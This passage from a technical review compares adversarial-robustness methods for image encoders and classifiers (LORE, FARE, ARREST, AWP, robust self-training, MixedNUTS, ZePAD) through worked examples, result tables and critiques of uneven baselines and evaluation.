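Training updates the encoder's weights to lower this expression and the multiplier $\lambda$ to raise it. When the clean embedding is too far from the original, the bracket is positive, so $\lambda$ rises. When the embedding is within the limit, the bracket is negative, so $\lambda$ falls towards zero and training puts relatively more weight on robustness.

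Storing one multiplier for every training image would be cumbersome, so LORE computes $\lambda(x)$ with a small two-layer network that takes the original embedding $f_0(x)$ as input. The network's last step, the softplus function $\log(1+e^a)$, turns any number $a$ into a positive multiplier. Images with similar embeddings receive similar multipliers, and training the network takes little extra time.

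### One encoder update and one multiplier update

Suppose that in the example $w=0.4$, $\lambda=2$ and $\rho=0.1$. The step sizes are chosen to make the effect visible.

1. Measure the clean embedding. Its squared distance from the original is $36\times0.6^2=12.96$, which exceeds the limit of 10 by 2.96.
2. Update the encoder (the primal update). The attacked distance has a gradient of $72\times1.4=100.8$ with respect to $w$, and the clean distance has a gradient of $-72\times0.6=-43.2$. The total is $100.8-2\times43.2=14.4$. A step of size 0.001 against it lowers $w$ to 0.386, so robustness still outweighs the limit.
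3. Update the multiplier (the dual update). The clean distance is now 13.59, which is 3.59 too high. The softplus input is 1.85 when $\lambda=2$, and the slope there is 0.865. A step of size 0.2 raises the input by $0.2\times3.59\times0.865=0.62$, and $\lambda$ becomes 2.56.
4. Compute the encoder's gradient again. It is now $99.8-2.56\times44.2=-13.3$, so the next update raises $w$ and brings the clean embedding back towards the limit.

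After many updates, $w$ settles at 0.473 and $\lambda$ at 2.79. LORE itself updates the encoder five times on each batch of adversarial images before updating the multiplier network once.

With a single image, a fixed penalty of weight 2.79 would lead to the same encoder. The multiplier network becomes useful when images differ, because an image with no fragile features needs no penalty, and a weight high enough for the most fragile image would restrict all the others unnecessarily. Khodabandeh and colleagues also tried one adjustable multiplier for all images, which enforces the limit only on average. It gave similar clean accuracy but considerably lower robust accuracy than the network.

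### The effect of ρ and the limits of the guarantee

To test how well $\rho$ controls the trade-off, Khodabandeh and colleagues trained ten encoders at 2/255 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Raising $\rho$ increased robust accuracy but lowered both clean accuracy and the similarity between new and original embeddings. At comparable clean accuracy, LORE was more robust than FARE with a fixed penalty.

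LORE also derives a guarantee from $\rho$. If an encoder meets the limit, its clean embedding has moved by at most $\sqrt\rho\,\|f_0(x)\|_2$. By the same argument as in FARE's theorem, its cosine similarity to any text then changes by at most $2\sqrt\rho$, which is 0.63 at $\rho=0.1$. A tighter calculation gives about half that, because a vector that moves by 32% of its length can turn by at most 18.4°, which changes a cosine by at most 0.32.

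Both figures are far too large to guarantee accuracy. At CLIP's low temperature, a change of 0.32 could reverse almost any prediction. If one class name leads another by 0.075, it is certain to stay ahead only if neither similarity changes by more than 0.0375. The published bound ensures this only if $\rho$ is below about 0.00035, but LORE used 0.1 or 0.2 when finetuning CLIP on ImageNet. The guarantee also applies only to clean images, and training can enforce the limit only on training images.

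Adjusting multipliers may not solve the constrained problem exactly for a neural network. Khodabandeh and colleagues bound the resulting gap, but their bound includes the term $L\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon$, where $k$ is the number of colour values in the image and $L$ measures how sharply the encoders respond to changes. For a 224 × 224 image at 2/255, this term is about $3L$. Their proof also sets the multipliers to zero at the solution, which is justified only when the limit is not restricting the encoder. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether LORE preserves accuracy.

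### LORE compared with FARE

The main comparison uses ViT-B/32, finetuned on ImageNet and tested on the same 13 datasets with the same two attacks as *Robust CLIP*. The original encoder has 64.0% clean accuracy.

| Training budget | FARE, clean | LORE, clean | FARE, 2/255 | LORE, 2/255 | FARE, 4/255 | LORE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.0% | 60.5% | 17.0% | 20.8% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
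| 2/255 | 54.1% | 57.0% | 26.7% | 29.6% | 9.4% | 10.8% |
| 4/255 | 44.7% | 50.2% | 30.1% | 35.0% | 18.2% | 22.5% |
| 8/255 | 31.0% | 41.2% | 23.8% | 31.9% | 18.0% | 24.2% |
| 10/255 | 28.0% | 41.2% | 22.2% | 30.3% | 17.1% | 22.5% |

LORE outperforms FARE in every comparison, and its lead in clean accuracy grows with the training budget, from 0.5 points to 13.2. But the largest leads are at budgets few users would choose. Training LORE at 8/255 instead of 4/255 lowers clean accuracy by nine points and adds only 1.7 points of robustness at 4/255.

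LORE mostly outperformed FARE on other encoders too. On ImageNet-100, ViT-B/16 trained at 4/255 had 58.1% clean accuracy and 19.0% robust accuracy at 4/255 with FARE, compared with 71.5% and 34.7% with LORE. Training at 8/255 reduced FARE's clean accuracy to 26.5%, while LORE's was 70.5%. Khodabandeh and colleagues also tested DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. For its small version, trained at 4/255, clean ImageNet accuracy was 69.2% with FARE and 77.3% with LORE, while robust accuracy at 4/255 was about the same (30.7% and 30.3%). For the larger version, both accuracies were higher with LORE.

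The robust accuracies reported for ConvNeXt-B trained at 8/255 must contain an error. When the attack budget doubles from 4/255 to 8/255, they rise from 35.7% to 43.4% with FARE and from 38.3% to 47.2% with LORE. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because an attacker with the larger budget can use every perturbation that the smaller one allows.

LORE's lead does not appear to come from gradient masking. Under the gradient-free Square Attack, LORE trained at 4/255 kept 33.5% accuracy at that budget and FARE kept 30.0%. Both models scored lower under the gradient-based attacks. LORE also lost less accuracy than FARE on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur and compression.

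### The strength of the FARE baseline

The FARE paper also includes ViT-B/32 encoders, which did better than the FARE encoders in the LORE comparison. The two papers' results for the original CLIP on clean images from the 13 datasets agree to within 0.1 points, so their evaluations are probably close enough to compare.

| Training budget | Encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | FARE, trained by Khodabandeh and colleagues | 60.0% | 17.0% | 1.8% |
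| 1/255 | FARE, trained by Schlarmann and colleagues | 60.5% | 20.1% | 2.9% |
| 1/255 | LORE | 60.5% | 20.8% | 3.0% |
| 4/255 | FARE, trained by Khodabandeh and colleagues | 44.7% | 30.1% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | FARE, trained by Schlarmann and colleagues | 48.6% | 33.7% | 21.9% |
| 4/255 | LORE | 50.2% | 35.0% | 22.5% |

LORE's lead almost disappears against the better FARE encoders when both are trained at 1/255. When both are trained at 4/255, the lead shrinks from 5.5 points to 1.6 on clean images, and from 4.9 to 1.3 under attack at 2/255.

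The number of weight updates may explain the difference. Schlarmann and colleagues used a total batch size of 128 images. Khodabandeh and colleagues used 448 on each of several GPUs, so their FARE encoders received far fewer updates per epoch at the same learning rate. They trained LORE with five updates per batch and found that three or five gave better clean and robust accuracy than one. They trained FARE for the same number of epochs and at the same learning rate as LORE, but do not mention matching the number of updates.

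LORE's own theory also suggests that the baseline, FARE, was not fully trained. FARE can reach every encoder that satisfies LORE's limit, because it has no limit of its own. Its lowest possible adversarial loss is therefore no higher than LORE's, and in the two-feature example it is less than half as large (36 against 78). If LORE is still more robust in practice, either FARE stopped short of its best solution or the limit helps the encoder generalise to new images. Khodabandeh and colleagues favour the first explanation, arguing that the limit steers training away from poor solutions. A low initial learning rate or a gradually rising perturbation budget, which helped in other forms of adversarial finetuning, might do the same.

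Comparing training times accounts for LORE's extra updates, and which method is faster depends on the network. On ImageNet-100, ViT-B/16 reached 35% robust accuracy at 2/255 after 31 minutes with LORE and 98 minutes with FARE. ViT-B/32 took 268 minutes with LORE and 285 with FARE, and ConvNeXt-B took 63 with LORE and 40 with FARE.

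## Comparison with stronger adversarial training

ARREST loses its robustness advantage when ordinary adversarial training stops at its best checkpoint, but it still has higher clean accuracy. A harder test compares representation constraints with adversarial training that researchers have strengthened by updating the weights differently, adding images or enlarging the network.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

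Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), published in 2020, attacks the network's weights as well as its images during training. The objective has a second maximisation:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta+v,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $v_l$ is the change to the weights $\theta_l$ of layer $l$, and $\gamma$ is a small fraction. Each update has four steps.

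1. Run PGD against the current weights to get adversarial images.
2. Shift the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss on those images, within the limit for each layer.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the shifted weights.
4. Undo the shift and apply that gradient to the original weights.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is similar to the sharpness-aware minimisation that SAFER applies to selected layers. Suppose two sets of weights have adversarial losses of 0.40 and 0.45 on the training images, but the worst small shift in the weights raises these to 0.90 and 0.50. The first set is better under ordinary adversarial training, but the second is better under AWP because AWP minimises the loss after the shift. Weights in a flat region, where small shifts barely change the loss, should also do well on new images, which would reduce robust overfitting. AWP needs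 no reference model and does not constrain hidden activations.

The table compares methods on WideResNet-34-10 without extra training images. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at 8/255. LAS-AT learns how to set the attack during training, and S²O uses second-order statistics of the weights. The figures for LAS-AT, S²O and AWP are the ones Suzuki and colleagues used for comparison.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
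|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 85.57% | 54.04% | 60.38% | 28.86% |
| LAS-AT | 86.23% | 53.58% | 61.80% | 29.03% |
| S²O | 85.67% | 54.10% | 63.40% | 27.60% |
| ARREST | 90.24% | 50.20% | 73.05% | 24.32% |
| AR-AT with weight averaging | 90.06% | 54.03% | 72.37% | 27.31% |

ARREST is more accurate than AWP on clean images but less accurate on attacked ones. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, ARREST makes 467 fewer errors than AWP when the images are clean and 384 more when they are attacked. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is 12.7 points higher than AWP's and its robust accuracy is 4.5 points lower.

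However, ARREST's first place on both summary scores for CIFAR-10 depends on Suzuki and colleagues having used the weaker of two AWP networks. *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, RobustBench's home page, lists the stronger one, which has the same architecture and used no extra data, at 85.36% clean and 56.17% robust accuracy. (The two results may differ because AWP works with different training losses, including that of TRADES.) The stronger network is 6.0 points more robust than ARREST. Its Sum is 141.53, compared with 140.44 for ARREST, and its ARDist on Suzuki and colleagues' curve is about 4.3, compared with 3.52.

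AR-AT provides better evidence that a representation constraint still helps. With weight averaging, it is as robust on CIFAR-10 as the AWP network in the table, and its clean accuracy is 4.5 points higher. Compared with the stronger AWP network, its clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher and its robust accuracy is 2.1 points lower.

Part of AR-AT's result comes from weight averaging. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues report 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ordinary adversarial training with weight averaging on PreActResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18. AR-AT with weight averaging reaches 86.44% and 50.28% on ResNet-18. Different teams trained the two networks, but the comparison suggests that the rest of AR-AT adds about three points of clean accuracy and little or no robustness when both methods use averaging.

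### ARREST combined with AWP

AWP changes where the trainer computes the gradient, while ARREST changes the loss and some of the inputs, so the two can work together. Suzuki and colleagues tried combining them on CIFAR-10 and plotted the results without giving numbers. They describe the combination as more robust than ARREST alone, with only a slight loss of clean accuracy.

The plot shows that AWP helps ARREST. It is more important here to know whether ARREST's constraints help when AWP is already in use, which would require plain finetuning with AWP as a baseline. The combination's position on the plot might be due to AWP and a good starting network, with little contribution from the distance penalty or noisy replay.

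Wang and colleagues considered it unfair to compare their method, RAAT, which was built on plain adversarial training, with rivals that used weight averaging and other additions. They therefore ran the right kind of test by adding RAAT to the code of ReBAT, a recent method that already averages its weights. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. These gains are small, but ReBAT was already a strong baseline.

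### Extra images

Suzuki and colleagues did make a direct comparison with additional training images. Robust self-training (RST) begins with a standard network that labels a large set of unlabelled images. Training then treats these labels as correct, even though some are wrong. In this experiment, each batch of 256 images was half labelled CIFAR-10 images and half additional ones, and the classification loss gave equal weight to the clean and adversarial versions:

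$$L_{\text{RST}}=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big).$$

RST trained a network from random weights for 200 epochs. ARREST used the same extra images and classification loss, but finetuned a standard network for 100 epochs under its two constraints.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ARREST, no extra images | 90.24% | 50.20% |
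| RST | 91.62% | 54.81% |
| ARREST with RST | 93.17% | 55.73% |

ARREST improves on RST by 1.6 points of clean accuracy and 0.9 points of robust accuracy. The robustness lead is small for single training runs, but nothing suggests that ARREST loses robustness here. Its clean accuracy of 93.17% is 2.2 points below the standard network's, compared with a gap of 5.1 points without the extra images. Adding the extra images to ARREST improves accuracy more than adding ARREST's constraints to RST does, especially under attack.

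The gain could come from the starting weights, the distance penalty or replay, because there was no ablation with the extra images. Half of the classification loss here is on clean images, which is further evidence that training on clean images does not by itself prevent robustness.

RST is also not the strongest method that uses extra images. In the results Croce and colleagues published with the RobustBench code, helper-based adversarial training reaches 91.47% clean and 62.83% robust accuracy on WideResNet-34-10 with extra data. ARREST with RST has 1.7 points higher clean accuracy and 7.1 points lower robust accuracy. The extra images and training schedules may differ, but ARREST trades robust accuracy for clean accuracy both with and without extra data.

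### Generated images and larger networks

More training images and larger networks have raised robust accuracy much more than any of the constraints have. The next table lists networks that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2020 and 2021. WideResNet-70-16 has about 267 million weights, nearly six times as many as WideResNet-34-10.

| Network | Training images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
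| WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 only | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 and extra real images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 and generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 and generated images | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 and generated images | 87.35% | 58.50% |

Extra real images raise the largest network's robust accuracy by 8.7 points and its clean accuracy by 5.8. Using 100 million images generated by a diffusion model instead gives the same robust accuracy but lower clean accuracy. This requires no new photographs, but it does require training the diffusion model, generating the images and training the classifier on them.

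The last row is the most useful for comparing methods, because its network is about the same size as ARREST's ResNet-18. ARREST's network has 86.63% clean and 46.14% robust accuracy. The PreActResNet-18 trained with generated images is 0.7 points more accurate on clean images and 12.4 points more accurate under attack. It is also more robust than the WideResNet-70-16 trained on CIFAR-10 alone. If a defender has the resources to use generated images, they help much more than a representation constraint at this network size.

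Stronger adversarial training doesn't make the constraint redundant. The largest network trained on generated images still has much lower clean accuracy than far smaller networks trained in the standard way, so there is a loss in accuracy that a constraint could reduce. ARREST's result with RST suggests that constraints can help when there are more images, but it covers only one network and one set of real images.

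The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Croce and colleagues' table, whose entries run to February 2022, is a WideResNet-70-16 trained with extra real images. It has 92.23% clean and 66.56% robust accuracy, while the leaderboard's best robust accuracy in late 2020 was already 65.87%. Without extra real images, the best robust accuracy rose much faster, from 57.14% to 66.10%, mainly because of generated data. These figures show the effect of data and model size, but they are not current records because the leaderboard has since grown.

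### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

ARREST and AWP both produce a single network that has to be accurate and robust. An alternative is to keep a standard network and use it alongside a robust one at test time. The simplest mixture averages their class probabilities:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x)=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{standard}}(x)+\alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}(x).$$

Suppose there are two classes and the robust network has weight $\alpha=0.6$ in the mixture. An attack makes the standard network assign probability 1 to the wrong class, while the robust network assigns 0.9 to the correct class. The mixture gives the correct class a probability of $0.6\times0.9=0.54$, so its prediction is correct. On a clean image, the standard network assigns probability 1 to the correct class and the robust network assigns it only 0.45. The mixture gives the correct class a probability of $0.4+0.6\times0.45=0.67$,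 so its prediction is also correct.

When the standard network is certain, the robust network changes the mixed prediction only if the robust network's preferred class leads by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is 0.67 here. Mixing therefore works well if the robust network is very confident when it is right under attack and much less confident when it is wrong on clean images. *MixedNUTS* (2024) increases this difference in confidence by applying a nonlinear function to the robust network's logits. A grid search chooses the function's three parameters, so neither network needs further training. The transformation hardly changes the robust network's own accuracy, and the benefit comes from its altered confidence.

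MixedNUTS combined robust networks from the top of RobustBench with standard networks trained on large datasets. On two benchmarks, it was more robust but less accurate on clean images than an earlier method that trains an additional network to control the mixture. On the first, MixedNUTS reached 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, compared with 95.23% and 68.06% for the earlier method. On the second, it reached 83.08% and 41.80%, compared with 85.21% and 38.72%.

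The mixture with 95.19% clean accuracy has 499.5 million parameters, more than ten times as many as WideResNet-34-10, and every image has to pass through both of its networks. Its accuracy also depends heavily on the quality of those networks, so comparing it with ARREST would not show whether mixing works better than a constraint. An informative attack has to target the whole mixture, because images that fool only one network may not change the combined prediction.

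### ZePAD: three encoders and a confidence rule

Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, also keep a network trained only on clean images. Their method, ZePAD, protects classifiers built on public image encoders. An attacker can download the same encoder and use it to design perturbations without knowing what the classifier is for.

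ZePAD runs three encoders on every image, each with its own classifier. Two are public encoders that the defender has finetuned on adversarial images. Their loss includes a representation constraint that works on relations between images: the distances between adversarial images' embeddings should follow the same pattern as those between the clean versions. The defender trains the remaining encoder on local clean data. If $m_i$ is the highest class probability from classifier $i$, its share of the final prediction is

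$$W_i=\frac{c_i}{c_1+c_2+c_3},\qquad c_i=m_i\,e^{3(m_i-0.5)} .$$

Suppose the clean encoder's classifier has a confidence of 0.95 on a clean image and the other two classifiers have 0.6 each. The clean encoder's classifier then gets a weight of 69%. Lei and colleagues expect an attack to lower that classifier's confidence and so shift weight to the robust encoders.

They tested encoders from 11 self-supervised training methods, which learn from images without labels. With CIFAR-10 for pretraining, finetuning and testing, average clean accuracy was 93.34% without the defence and 93.57% with it. Accuracy under AdvEncoder, their main attack, rose from 22.41% to 78.27%. "Zero-sacrifice" is true of the average, but four of the 11 encoders lost clean accuracy, by up to 3.8 points.

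Some of ZePAD's larger gains in clean accuracy have little to do with defence. With encoders pretrained on ImageNet and tested on street-number photographs, clean accuracy rose from 65.15% to 94.35%. But ZePAD includes an encoder trained on the street numbers, whereas the undefended system relies on the public encoder. An undefended system that also used that encoder would be a fairer baseline.

The 78.27% is also not comparable with AutoAttack results, even though the perturbation budget was larger, at 10/255. The five attacks exploit weaknesses of public encoders and don't tailor the perturbation to the complete classifier. They are weaker than AutoAttack, which reduces the accuracy of undefended CIFAR networks to zero, whereas one undefended system kept 47.13% accuracy under AdvEncoder. In the test that Lei and colleagues call white-box, the attacker knows the pretraining data and the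 encoders in the robust branch. An attacker with full knowledge of ZePAD would also target the clean encoder and the confidence rule.

Such an attacker has an obvious way to exploit the confidence rule. Suppose the attack makes the clean encoder's classifier 99% confident in a wrong class, while the other two classifiers each give the correct class 80%. The clean encoder then gets 52% of the weight, and the wrong class wins although both robust encoders are right. Standard networks are often confidently wrong under a strong attack, so this case needs testing. A plain average of the three would resist this attack. In Lei and colleagues' experiments, it did almost as well as the confidence rule, with 93.69% clean and 75.84% robust accuracy against the rule's 93.56% and 77.74%.

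ZePAD takes about 32% more time per batch than a single encoder and uses 2.3 times the memory (156.50 MB compared with 67.04 MB). Training requires two adversarial finetuning runs and one clean pretraining run, but the defender can reuse the encoders for several tasks.

### An estimate of training cost

ARREST and AWP produce networks that are equally fast at test time, but they take different amounts of compute to train. The figures below are estimates from counting passes through the network. One unit is one epoch of standard training, and a forward pass alone counts as a third of a unit.

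| Training | Calculation | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 100 epochs | 100 × 1 | 100 |
| Adversarial training, 100 epochs | 100 × (10 PGD steps + 1 update) | 1,100 |
| Adversarial training with AWP, 100 epochs | 100 × (10 + 1 + 1 for the weight attack) | 1,200 |
| ARREST | 100 + 20 × 11 + about 10 for the constraints | 330 |

The 10 units for ARREST's constraints cover 20 epochs of forward passes through the reference model and 10 epochs of the drift check. The total is an upper estimate, because images selected for noisy replay need no PGD. If every image in the first ten epochs were selected, the total would fall to about 230 units. A defender who already has a standard network can also skip the first 100 units.

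ARREST has the advantage of needing less computation, but its evaluation lacks a baseline that uses the same amount. That amount would allow 30 epochs of adversarial training from random weights, and such a short run might avoid some robust overfitting. Comparing this run with ARREST would show how much the clean pretraining and the constraints contribute when computation is equal.

ARREST with RST takes far more computation than ARREST alone. If each epoch includes every labelled image and an equal number of extra images, and each image needs ten PGD steps plus a clean and an adversarial training pass, then 100 epochs take the equivalent of $100\times2\times12=2{,}400$ passes over the labelled set, excluding pretraining and the constraints. RST's 200 epochs take about 4,800. ARREST with RST therefore beat RST alone with roughly half the computation.

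### Why published comparisons are uneven

Many of the numbers in these comparisons come from different teams, and researchers rarely retrain the methods they compare with. Suzuki and colleagues listed 22 earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and retrained none of them. They copied ten results from papers, took nine from RobustBench and tested three released networks themselves. On CIFAR-100, they retrained one of 13 baselines. Skipping retraining saves a lot of computation, but differences in schedule, code and checkpoint selection then look like differences between methods.

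Such differences can be very large. Wang and colleagues' two comparison tables for CIFAR-100 both include MAIL, which gives training images different weights. MAIL has 60.74% clean and 22.44% robust accuracy with ResNet-18, but 46.50% and 16.70% with PreActResNet-18. The two architectures are so similar that they probably do not explain the 14-point gap in clean accuracy. The same method can therefore appear competitive or very poor depending on which published result a researcher copies.

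According to RobustBench, its results for TRADES and LBGAT use the slightly smaller budget of 0.031. Suzuki and colleagues took their TRADES figure from RobustBench but tested LBGAT's released network themselves, so TRADES had a slightly easier test.

Random variation is easier to judge in Wang and colleagues' study because they averaged three runs of each method they trained themselves. The standard baselines' AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10 varied by about 0.2 to 0.4 points. ARREST trails AWP by 3.8 points, much more than this variation, but its 0.9-point lead over RST is less certain.

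Tuning can also favour a new method over its baselines. In Lei and colleagues' comparison on STL10, PGD-based adversarial training has only 22.19% clean accuracy, while the undefended encoder has 66.14%. Ngnawé and colleagues found similar failures when they adversarially finetuned a standard network on a new task at a fixed perturbation budget, and raising the budget gradually often fixed them. Because the PGD baseline barely learned the task, ZePAD's 82.07% in the same comparison is weak evidence of how it would perform against a well-tuned baseline.
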